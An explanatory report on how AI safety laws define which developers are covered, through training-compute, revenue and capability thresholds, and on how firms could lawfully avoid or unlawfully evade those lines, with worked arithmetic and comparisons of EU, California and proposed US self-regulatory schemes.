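# Coverage Thresholds for Mandatory Oversight of AI Developers, and How Firms Can Evade Them

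## Why mandatory oversight needs a threshold, and why firms avoid it

A coverage threshold is the test in a law that decides who owes the law's obligations. Such thresholds are common in banking, tax and environmental statutes. A bank just under a size cutoff, for example, avoids reports that a slightly larger bank must file. In AI policy, the obligations include safety testing before release, outside audits and incident reports, and most people who propose them want them to apply only to the few companies that build the most powerful systems. To do that, lawmakers have to choose something measurable about a company or its models (the trigger) and set a cutoff. They have used or considered four triggers: the computation used to train a model, the developer's revenue or spending, what the model can do, and how many people use it. Wherever the cutoff is, a company near it has a reason to end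 up on the side with fewer obligations.

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that serves as the base for many products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People in the field call the most capable ones "frontier" models, but they have no agreed boundary for the term, which is much of the difficulty in setting a threshold. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. AI rules often use the figure of 10^26 FLOP. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would need almost four months.

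A loosely drafted definition can fail to count compute or money from post-training, distillation or affiliates. Post-training is any training after the first large run, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains similar abilities with less compute. An affiliate of a company is any company that controls it, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it.

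### Self-regulatory organizations

Much of the American debate in 2026 has been about one form of compulsory oversight, the self-regulatory organization (SRO). An SRO is a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members, while a government agency, the supervisor, approves or rejects what it does. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) lists an SRO's key features as mandatory membership, industry funding and a supervisor that can direct or veto its actions. Congress has also used the form for futures trading, electric grid reliability and horse racing.

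*AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) explains that FINRA's power over brokers comes from mandatory membership. A company that sells shares to the public can choose its exchange, and so its rules, but every brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, funded by industry fees. Its staff examine members and investigate suspected violations, and its sanctions range from fines and restitution to a permanent bar from the business. A broker can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy points out that Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organization (SRO) until 1983, almost half a century after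 the SEC began governing markets through such bodies.

The argument for making AI oversight mandatory is about competition. A company that spends more on safety releases its models later and loses customers, and it may then lose the investors who pay for its next round of compute. Thomas cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A voluntary association cannot fix this, because the firm most inclined to undercut the others is the least likely to join. The industry already has such an association, the Frontier Model Forum. When Thomas wrote in April, every major frontier lab except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it.

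A mandatory scheme must also define who has to join, which a voluntary one can leave open. For brokers, the activity mostly determines this, because a firm that wants to trade securities must register with FINRA. But universities, start-ups and hobbyists all train AI models, and nobody proposes to enrol them. Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members. The law would have to pick that dozen out of a very large number of organizations doing the same kind of work at different scales, and in a group so small, missing even one firm would leave a large gap in coverage.

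### The 2026 proposals

Thomas's April article defined membership loosely. Congress could require every AI company that met "certain parameters" to join, and these might include compute, revenue and research spending. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) took up the idea and called the body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. Google accepts 10^26 FLOP as a first criterion but wants to replace it promptly with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

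Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a proposal for a standards body on July 14. According to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, the leading labs would fund the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. The body's benchmarks would determine which models count as frontier. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing about 30 days before release. Later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, taking part would become a condition of deployment in the United States, once the process had been shown to work. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, objected to the voluntary start and asked for a precise roadmap to a mandatory system. While submission is voluntary, a firm that dislikes the body can decline to take part, so it has no need to evade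 a threshold.

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal's reprint of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan and President Trump had not yet seen it. It remained unclear what tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do. In early September, Hoefer still described the administration as "reportedly considering" the idea.

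Thomas published the fullest design on July 30. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board, member firms would elect the industry governors, and membership would extend to any entity with a model above 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that the supervisor would control and revise. Unlike FINRA, his design separates having to obey the rules from having a vote on them. Foreign developers would have to comply without votes or board seats. Companies that deploy open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download, would answer to the supervisor and stay outside the SRO. So even an SRO needs separate definitions of "covered" and "member", and a firm might object to one status much more than the other.

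### Where federal legislation stands

Congress has enacted none of this. In mid-September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft Senate bill under negotiation that would put a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. By the end of the month, talks between Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quoted Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the election.

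On September 29 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department. He sought unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was under imminent threat. Senator Ted Cruz objected. He said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", and that a federal standard must also address the patchwork of state laws. The same day the White House released a joint commitment,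 signed by Trump and technology executives, that makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. It says that turning the steps into law "may make sense" over time.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, responded in October with a framework based on government standards and continuous testing. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) notes that the framework contains no legislative text, so it has no threshold to examine. However, its call for heightened review of systems that "exhibit dangerous capabilities" suggests a capability trigger.

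Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that AI bills were still in committee in December, while two House Democrats and a House Republican were launching a caucus on AI safety. The incoming majority argues that the speed of AI development demands action, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), a December 4 Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast. For now, only European and state laws set binding thresholds.

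### Testing the model or testing the company

All these plans use phrases like "frontier developer", which a drafter can define in two ways. A model-based test is based on features of a particular model, such as the compute used to build it or its score on a test of hacking ability. A company-based test uses the firm's finances, such as its revenue or research budget. Thomas cites the European Union's AI Act, which sets a compute threshold, as an example of the first approach, and Anthropic's June white paper, which combines financial triggers, as an example of the second.

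Tests that measure models and tests that measure companies cover different firms. A compute or capability test can cover a twenty-person start-up that has trained one very dangerous model and sold nothing, but a revenue test cannot. A revenue test can instead cover a large retailer whose modest demand-forecasting models threaten no one. Firms also have different ways to avoid each kind of test. A firm gains by controlling what counts as one company if the law measures companies, or what counts as one model if it measures models. What counts as one model depends on where a training run begins and ends, whether later training belongs to that run, and whether a model derived from another starts again from zero.

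Any threshold can go wrong by covering harmless firms or by missing dangerous ones. Google's paper calls a FLOP count alone "both over- and under-broad" as a measure of risk. Moving the threshold mostly trades one error for the other, since a lower threshold covers more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. Reducing both errors requires a trigger that tracks danger more closely.

Covering a harmless firm wastes money and may put off new entrants, which is why Hoefer, in the Washington Examiner, would exempt ordinary deployers, start-ups that use someone else's model and researchers experimenting with open systems. Missing a dangerous firm leaves its risk unchecked and restores the competitive pressure that compulsory membership was meant to remove, because every covered developer has a rival with lower costs. Avoidance causes more dangerous firms to be missed, particularly those with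 the most to gain from escaping oversight.

### The arithmetic of staying below the line

A firm near a threshold comes out ahead by staying under it when

C > D + pF

C is the compliance cost that the firm avoids by staying below the threshold. D is the cost of staying below it, in legal fees, duplicated staff or a weaker product. p is the probability that the supervisor establishes a breach, and F is the resulting penalty, including the cost of any order to comply after all. The table gives some examples, with invented numbers in millions of dollars a year.

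| Case | C | D | p | F | D + pF | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the work between two companies, arguably in breach | 40 | 15 | 0.2 | 50 | 25 | Stay below |
| Same, with triple the penalty | 40 | 15 | 0.2 | 150 | 45 | Comply |
| Same as the first, with triple the chance of detection | 40 | 15 | 0.6 | 50 | 45 | Comply |
| Same split, clearly lawful | 40 | 15 | 0 | 50 | 15 | Stay below |
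| Train a much weaker model | 40 | 300 | 0 | 50 | 300 | Comply |

In the clearly lawful case, p is zero, so the size of the fine makes no difference. Congress could raise F to a billion dollars and the firm would still split. Deterring it takes a definition under which the split no longer works, or a rule that makes the split a breach. In the last row, the firm can get under the line only by giving up something customers pay for, and most firms in that position will comply without much policing. Compliance therefore depends largely on whether a firm can get under the line cheaply while keeping the capable model.

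D also depends on how a law combines its triggers. If the law covers only firms that exceed both a compute line and a revenue line, a firm can avoid coverage by staying under either one. It will choose the cheaper option, so D is the smaller of the two costs. If exceeding either line is enough, the firm has to stay under both, and D is roughly the sum of the two costs. Requiring both triggers burdens fewer harmless firms but makes the law easier to evade.

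Thomas argues that compliance costs are not much of a barrier in this industry, since frontier models already cost billions of dollars in compute. That fairly answers the worry that rules will shut out new entrants, but firms may still avoid the rules, because they weigh C against D, and D may be no more than the price of some paperwork and a second set of accounts. C may also be larger than the audit bill. If a new model would earn $5 million a day (another invented figure), each week of delay costs $35 million. Warner's bill would give the board 45 days with a model before release, though a developer could run its own tests during that period, which would make the added delay shorter than 45 days.

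Institutional design can reduce the part of C that a firm can escape. Hassabis proposes that the leading labs fund the standards body, so a lab that avoided being classed as one might save its share. Thomas would instead charge the companies that sell computing power and let them pass the cost on to all their customers. A developer just under the threshold would also pay that charge, so staying under it would not save this money. He also suggests that the government buy only from firms that follow the SRO's standards. A developer with federal customers would then lose those sales by staying out, and that loss counts toward D.

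Finance offers some evidence that firms reason this way, though it is one former official's judgment, without figures. Brad Bennett, once FINRA's head of enforcement, has said that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay a multimillion-dollar fine now and then "than devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations". Kahn reports the remark as part of a wider complaint that FINRA is soft on the firms that fund it. These brokerages cannot leave FINRA, so they are breaking rules that cover them rather than avoiding coverage, but the same comparison applies with D close to zero, which leaves C against pF.

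Kahn also cites FINRA, which gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted". According to SLCG Economic Consulting, FINRA labelled no firm in the first year, although SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises securities litigators, who have their own interest in finding bad brokers. Still, if a regulator never uses a power, p stays near zero whatever the statute allows.

### Avoidance, evasion and efficiency

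Three hypothetical developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, operate under a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Each reports training a new model with 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Alder had planned a larger run but cut it back when its lawyers pointed out the threshold. Birch used 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP and left some of it out of its report. Cedar found a better training method and got the model it wanted with less compute, without considering the law. From the reported figure alone, the supervisor cannot tell the three cases apart.

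Birch's conduct is unlawful evasion, for which the usual remedies are audits to raise p and fines to raise F. Alder's avoidance is lawful unless the statute has an anti-circumvention clause, which applies the rules to arrangements made to escape them. Stopping Alder may not be desirable. If the smaller run produced a weaker and safer model, the law has done some good without an inspection. Alder's avoidance becomes a problem if it then recovers the lost capability through post-training or distillation that the definition doesn't count.

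Cedar has done nothing that it would make sense to penalize. Its D is negative because it saves money by using less compute, and it would fall under the line even if C were zero. Yet if Cedar's model can do what Birch's can, both pose the same danger to the public. The trigger no longer measures what the legislature cared about, and only changing the trigger or the line will help.

Real firms will be harder to classify than these examples. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, many observers speculated, as Kahn reports, that it had distilled the model from the outputs of Anthropic's or OpenAI's systems. Distillation saves a great deal of money, so a developer might choose it even if there were no threshold. A compute threshold would give that developer a second reason to distill, which is to stay below the threshold. A clause that depends on the developer's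 purpose would then require evidence of that second reason, such as an internal email. Statistics can help in some fields, because firms like Alder cluster just below a threshold, a pattern known as bunching, while firms like Cedar are scattered. But there are only about a dozen frontier developers, which may be too few for bunching to be visible.

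## Training-compute triggers

The coverage thresholds now in force in Europe and the American states start from training compute. A developer can estimate it with one line of arithmetic. For a large language model,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the total number of training operations, in FLOP. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that make up the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it reads in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two to multiply the parameter by an incoming value and add the product to a sum, and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

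An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) applies the formula to some small models. Training a language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another model, with only 600 million parameters, took more, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so P should be the number of active parameters.

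Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP is 4% below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If the developer then uses another 5 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

Even in this small example, the total depends on which operations are counted. In reinforcement learning, the model writes attempts at a problem, and the developer then adjusts the parameters based on how good the attempts were. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and the adjustment takes about six. If the developer trains once on every token the model writes, writing accounts for a quarter of the 5 × 10^24 operations. Counting only the adjustments would give a total of 9.975 × 10^25, which would put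 the model below the threshold again.

A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 50% of peak, which the Commission assumes in its examples, the 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP run would take 30,000 of these chips about 75 days. If the developer put the achieved share at 55% instead, the same chips and days would give 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP.

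The European Commission lets developers use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, provided they document their assumptions. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold. This margin hardly matters for a model ten times over a threshold, but a firm that wants to be just under one has a reason to prefer whichever method gives the lower number.

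### What the European and American lines count

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or expecting to reach it, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, though it can contest the classification.

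The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The model must also be able to generate language, or turn text into images or video. This test is only indicative. For example, a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP does not count as general-purpose if it can do nothing else well.

California set its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. New York and Illinois also use 10^26, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been revoked. California's definitions, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, cover any "foundation model" trained with more than that number of "integer or floating-point operations". A person becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as they start a training run meant to exceed the threshold. Some duties also depend on revenue.

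The EU presumes that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but California does not classify the same model as a frontier model. The two thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and the jurisdictions also add up compute differently.

The European Commission generally counts all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities toward the 10^25 threshold, including much that was used outside the training runs. If a developer has a model write 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the examples are publicly accessible. If it builds a model by merging the parameters of earlier ones, it must also count the compute used to train them. The Commission excludes compute for safety testing and for work that only informed the developer's staff, such as failed experiments.

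California's definition covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The table compares the two.

| Compute spent on | Europe (10^25) | California (10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| The first large training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before release | Counts | Counts |
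| Writing private training data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Writing training data that is publicly accessible | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model, which grades answers during reinforcement learning | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Safety testing and failed experiments | Excluded | Not mentioned |
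| Answering users after release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The gap most likely to matter in California is the compute used to produce machine-written training data. In an article written with staff from Google DeepMind's AI policy newsletter, the research organization Epoch AI estimated that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took about 25% as much compute as pre-training (the first large run), though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. A similar share in the worked example would add 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and put the model well over 10^26 under the European counting method. In California, the developer could argue that generating data is not part of "the original training run", and a court would have to decide.

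California also counts integer operations, which closes a different gap. Most AI training today uses floating-point arithmetic, a format for numbers with fractional parts, and the AI Act measures only that. If a developer switched to integer arithmetic, its operations would still count in California, but it could argue that they don't count under the AI Act. The Commission does count all floating-point operations equally, whatever their precision, so using lower-precision ones doesn't reduce the total.

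The Commission's guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidelines describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, and it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

### The European figure in 2026

The EU's training-compute threshold was still 10^25 on September 10, 2026, when *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) listed it as in force. In February, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), citing an internal note, included a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission hadn't committed to one. An undated notice from the news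 service MLex mentions a Commission briefing to EU countries "in September" on plans to update the figure.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on October 21, 2026, describes the amendment as a response to problems such as missing technical standards and slow set-up of national authorities. The compute threshold can be changed without another such law, because Article 51, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes that necessary.

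### The case for compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, defend the trigger in detail. They begin with scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between a model's training compute and its prediction errors. More compute generally means fewer errors, and models that predict better tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if misused. People also use it more widely, so its failures do more harm.

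Compute is also easy to calculate, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. A supervisor can't test a model's hacking ability before the model exists, or count its users before release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, explains that some obligations apply to the training itself, such as rules on handling training data, and a developer can't follow them if it learns only after release that the law covers it.

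Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer uses. Heim and Koessler point to cloud providers, which could confirm a customer's usage without seeing its methods. A developer with its own data centers has no such provider, so a supervisor would need access to the developer's records. Otherwise the firm decides for itself whether it is covered. Bommasani and colleagues warn that few firms may comply in that case, citing an earlier New York AI rule that left the decision to the regulated firms.

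Finally, Heim and Koessler consider compute hard to game, because a firm that cuts its compute to stay below the threshold will generally produce a weaker and therefore less risky model. They limit this claim to "a given model architecture and training algorithm". Alder, the hypothetical firm that shrank its training run, would lose capability if it changed nothing else. But firms change their training methods all the time, and most objections to compute triggers stem from this.

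### Efficiency gains

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a compute threshold that separates dangerous models from harmless ones this year will let some dangerous ones through later. The computer scientist Sara Hooker made this objection in 2024. According to Heim and Koessler's summary of the paper, Hooker questions compute as a measure of risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete.

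They reply that efficiency improves gradually, and that regulators can adjust the threshold as this happens. They also doubt that the threshold should always move down. Better efficiency is a reason to lower it, but a regulator has reason to raise it if models near the threshold turn out to be fairly safe, or if cheaper computing brings many small developers over it.

Gradual change helps a supervisor that reviews its threshold regularly, but individual firms near the threshold may still escape it by waiting. If methods became twice as efficient every year, for example, a firm that would need 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train a certain model today could train it next year with 0.8 × 10^26 and stay outside the law. A leading lab could hardly accept a year's delay, but a follower might not mind. A firm could also get below the threshold at once through one unusually good idea, as the hypothetical Cedar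 did.

### Post-training

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They argued that the scaling laws describe pre-training and that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the compute. The largest increase they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Developers and their customers also fine-tune a given model many times, and measuring the compute again each time would be burdensome. Heim and Koessler accepted that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

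Later evidence weakens that recommendation. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that Epoch believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o by training it to reason at length before answering. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch guesses that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have made almost no difference. Some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer on each question rather than from the extra training.

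The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 10% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. According to Epoch, the reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as the pre-training. Epoch also found that compute for this kind of training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, and that it could soon make up most of the total.

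Under a pre-training-only rule, the model in the worked example would stay outside the law however much reinforcement learning its developer added. California and the EU were right to count reinforcement learning, but they count one operation of it the same as one of pre-training, even where it does far more for the model. A legislature could give reinforcement learning a greater weight, but nobody knows what the weight should be, and Epoch notes that it may depend on how strong the pre-trained model was.

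Heim and Koessler are still right to worry that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model may not know how much compute went into training it. Requiring every such company to recalculate the total would burden many harmless firms.

### The weak link to risk

Two models with the same training compute can pose very different risks. Bommasani and colleagues note that compute varies widely between models for text, images and other media, and does not reflect how a developer distributes its model or who adopts it. They conclude that a compute threshold should not be used alone, and would work best as a first filter for developers who deserve a closer look.

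Heim and Koessler call compute a "crude proxy" for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would use the threshold mainly to trigger notification and testing. The test results would determine what safeguards the developer needs. If the tests found little danger, the developer could drop any precautions it had taken in the meantime.

A filter of this kind handles harmless models above the threshold fairly well, because their developers only have to complete some paperwork and a round of tests. It misses dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody tests. The case for the filter also weakens as more obligations depend on the threshold. Heim and Koessler were defending something milder than the compulsory membership that Thomas attaches to 10^26 FLOP. Few firms will go to much trouble to avoid filling in a form, but compulsory membership gives them a stronger reason to stay below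 the threshold.

Heim and Koessler concede that other measures, including tests of what a model can do, track risk better, but argue that these are much harder to carry out and mostly come too late to serve as a first filter.

### Compute spent after training

Developers can also make a model more capable after training it. A model often answers better when it spends more compute on inference, the process of producing answers once trained. It can reason for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best. Epoch AI adds that tools also help. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes the underlying model a much better programmer by connecting it to other software, with no additional training.

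A training-compute figure does not include the compute a model uses at inference. Ansari reviewed the EU's Act, Biden's order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them addresses inference. He suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that samples or reasons at length. He offers this as an illustration and does not support it with an experiment. According to Ansari, Hooker goes further and argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and that risk does not always rise with compute, in part because capability depends on how people use a model.

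Inference also uses compute, which limits how far a business can rely on it. If the smaller model in Ansari's example has 100 billion active parameters and writes a million tokens per task, each task takes 2 × 10^17 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. The developer saved 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP in training, so inference would use up that saving after about 500 million tasks, ignoring the compute the larger model would have used for its own answers. A company with a billion users might reach that number in days, but someone who wants help with one cyberattack needs only a few tasks. Long inference is therefore an inefficient way for a mass-market developer to stay under a threshold, but the compute it requires does little to protect the public from someone who uses a small model for a rare and dangerous purpose.

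A legislature can't easily fix this by adding inference to the total. The developer doesn't know in advance how much inference compute its customers will use, and it may never know if they run a downloaded copy on their own machines. Ansari would keep the training threshold to identify models early and add separate controls on deployment. Epoch expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that use the most compute. If so, a threshold meant to identify those developers would still work.

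### How many models cross each line

Epoch AI kept a list of publicly known models that it estimated took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The list had 33 entries when Epoch stopped updating it in mid-2025. Epoch thought another 22 models were probably below that threshold but couldn't rule them out. It gave point estimates for 25 of the 33, and only two of those were above 10^26 FLOP. These were xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose estimate was more speculative. At that time, a law would have covered a few dozen models at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP but only a handful at the American threshold of 10^26.

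Many more models will have passed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by now. In April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 30, 2025) is the main forecast of how many models will exceed the 10^26 threshold. It projects the size of each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumes that the year's other models are distributed below it in the pattern seen since 2010, and counts how many would exceed the threshold. The forecast covers three scenarios.

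| Scenario | Largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

The forecast covers only "notable" models, such as those that set records or attract heavy use. It counts a base model and the versions post-trained from it as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once. A law that treated each version separately would cover more models.

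In the median scenario, 235 models would exceed 10^26 by 2030, but only about 11 would come within a factor of ten of that year's largest run. One developer can own several models, so a self-regulatory organization could have fewer than 235 members. Still, a fixed threshold of 10^26 would probably bring in far more firms than the dozen or so that Thomas expects.

The same growth changes which firms can stay below the threshold. In Epoch's median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. Starting from Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, two years at that rate gives nearly 10^28. A frontier lab could then stay below 10^26 only by cutting its training compute by about 99%, which few would consider just to avoid an audit. Firms one or two years behind would have a real choice, and some of them may have models as capable as the ones that worried legislators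 when they set the threshold.

### Whether newer models use more compute

Epoch AI's estimates for successive models from the same developers suggest that training runs were growing through mid-2025. If efficiency gains had instead been shrinking them, leading developers might have fallen below a fixed compute threshold without trying.

| Developer | Earlier model (FLOP) | Later model (FLOP) | Ratio |
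|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-2, 3.0 × 10^25 | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 | 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10^25 | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 | 9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 | 3 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large, 1.1 × 10^25 | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2 × 10^25 (still in training) | 1.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 × 10^25 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.4 × 10^25 | 0.9 |

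Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a lower training-compute estimate than its predecessor, and the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. The increases for xAI's models and Anthropic's Opus line are large, although Epoch labels the Opus 4 figure speculative.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner. Poleg's *Frontier training compute*, with data to August 2026, finds that the estimated compute of the largest training run to date in Epoch's database is still growing exponentially. So the biggest developers are still setting records, but a chart of records can't go down, and it would look the same if most other new models used less compute than the ones they replaced.

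Epoch's method is also weak evidence about efficiency because, when a developer discloses too little, Epoch often estimates compute from the model's test scores. A model that scores well because of a better training method will then appear to have used more compute than it did. When Epoch tried the method on models whose compute was known, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An estimate of 10^26 could easily mean anything from 4.5 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^26, and a supervisor would need the developer's training records to tell whether a model in that range was above the 10^26 threshold.

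## Revenue and spending triggers

A supervisor can check a company's revenue more easily than its training compute, because revenue already appears in tax returns and often in audited accounts. California, New York and Illinois use both measures. Each imposes basic duties on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and heavier duties on those whose annual revenue also exceeds $500 million.

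### How California arrived at $500 million

California's first attempt, the 2024 bill SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train, whatever the size of the company. As Ball and Ramakrishnan explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), legislators added the dollar figure because critics expected cheaper computing to bring ordinary models over the FLOP threshold.

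A cost threshold loosens automatically as computing gets cheaper, even if a model trained with the same amount of compute is as dangerous as before. H100 chips running at half their peak speed need roughly 56 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations, which would cost about $112 million at $2 an hour. If the price fell to $1, a developer could perform nearly 1.8 × 10^26 operations before spending $100 million.

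Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing in part that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53 in 2025, at first with no revenue or spending test. Amendments that July added a $100 million revenue test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

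By September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The committee's September analysis lists the increase among several concessions to the bill's opponents, who also got a plan for independent audits removed and the maximum penalty cut from $10 million to $1 million. The September amendments also created a lower tier of duties. The July version would have exempted developers below its revenue threshold, but the final version places some duties on every developer above 10^26 FLOP, so companies earning between $100 million and $500 million got lighter duties rather than none.

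SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Its final text defines a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to Mayer Brown's summary (2025).

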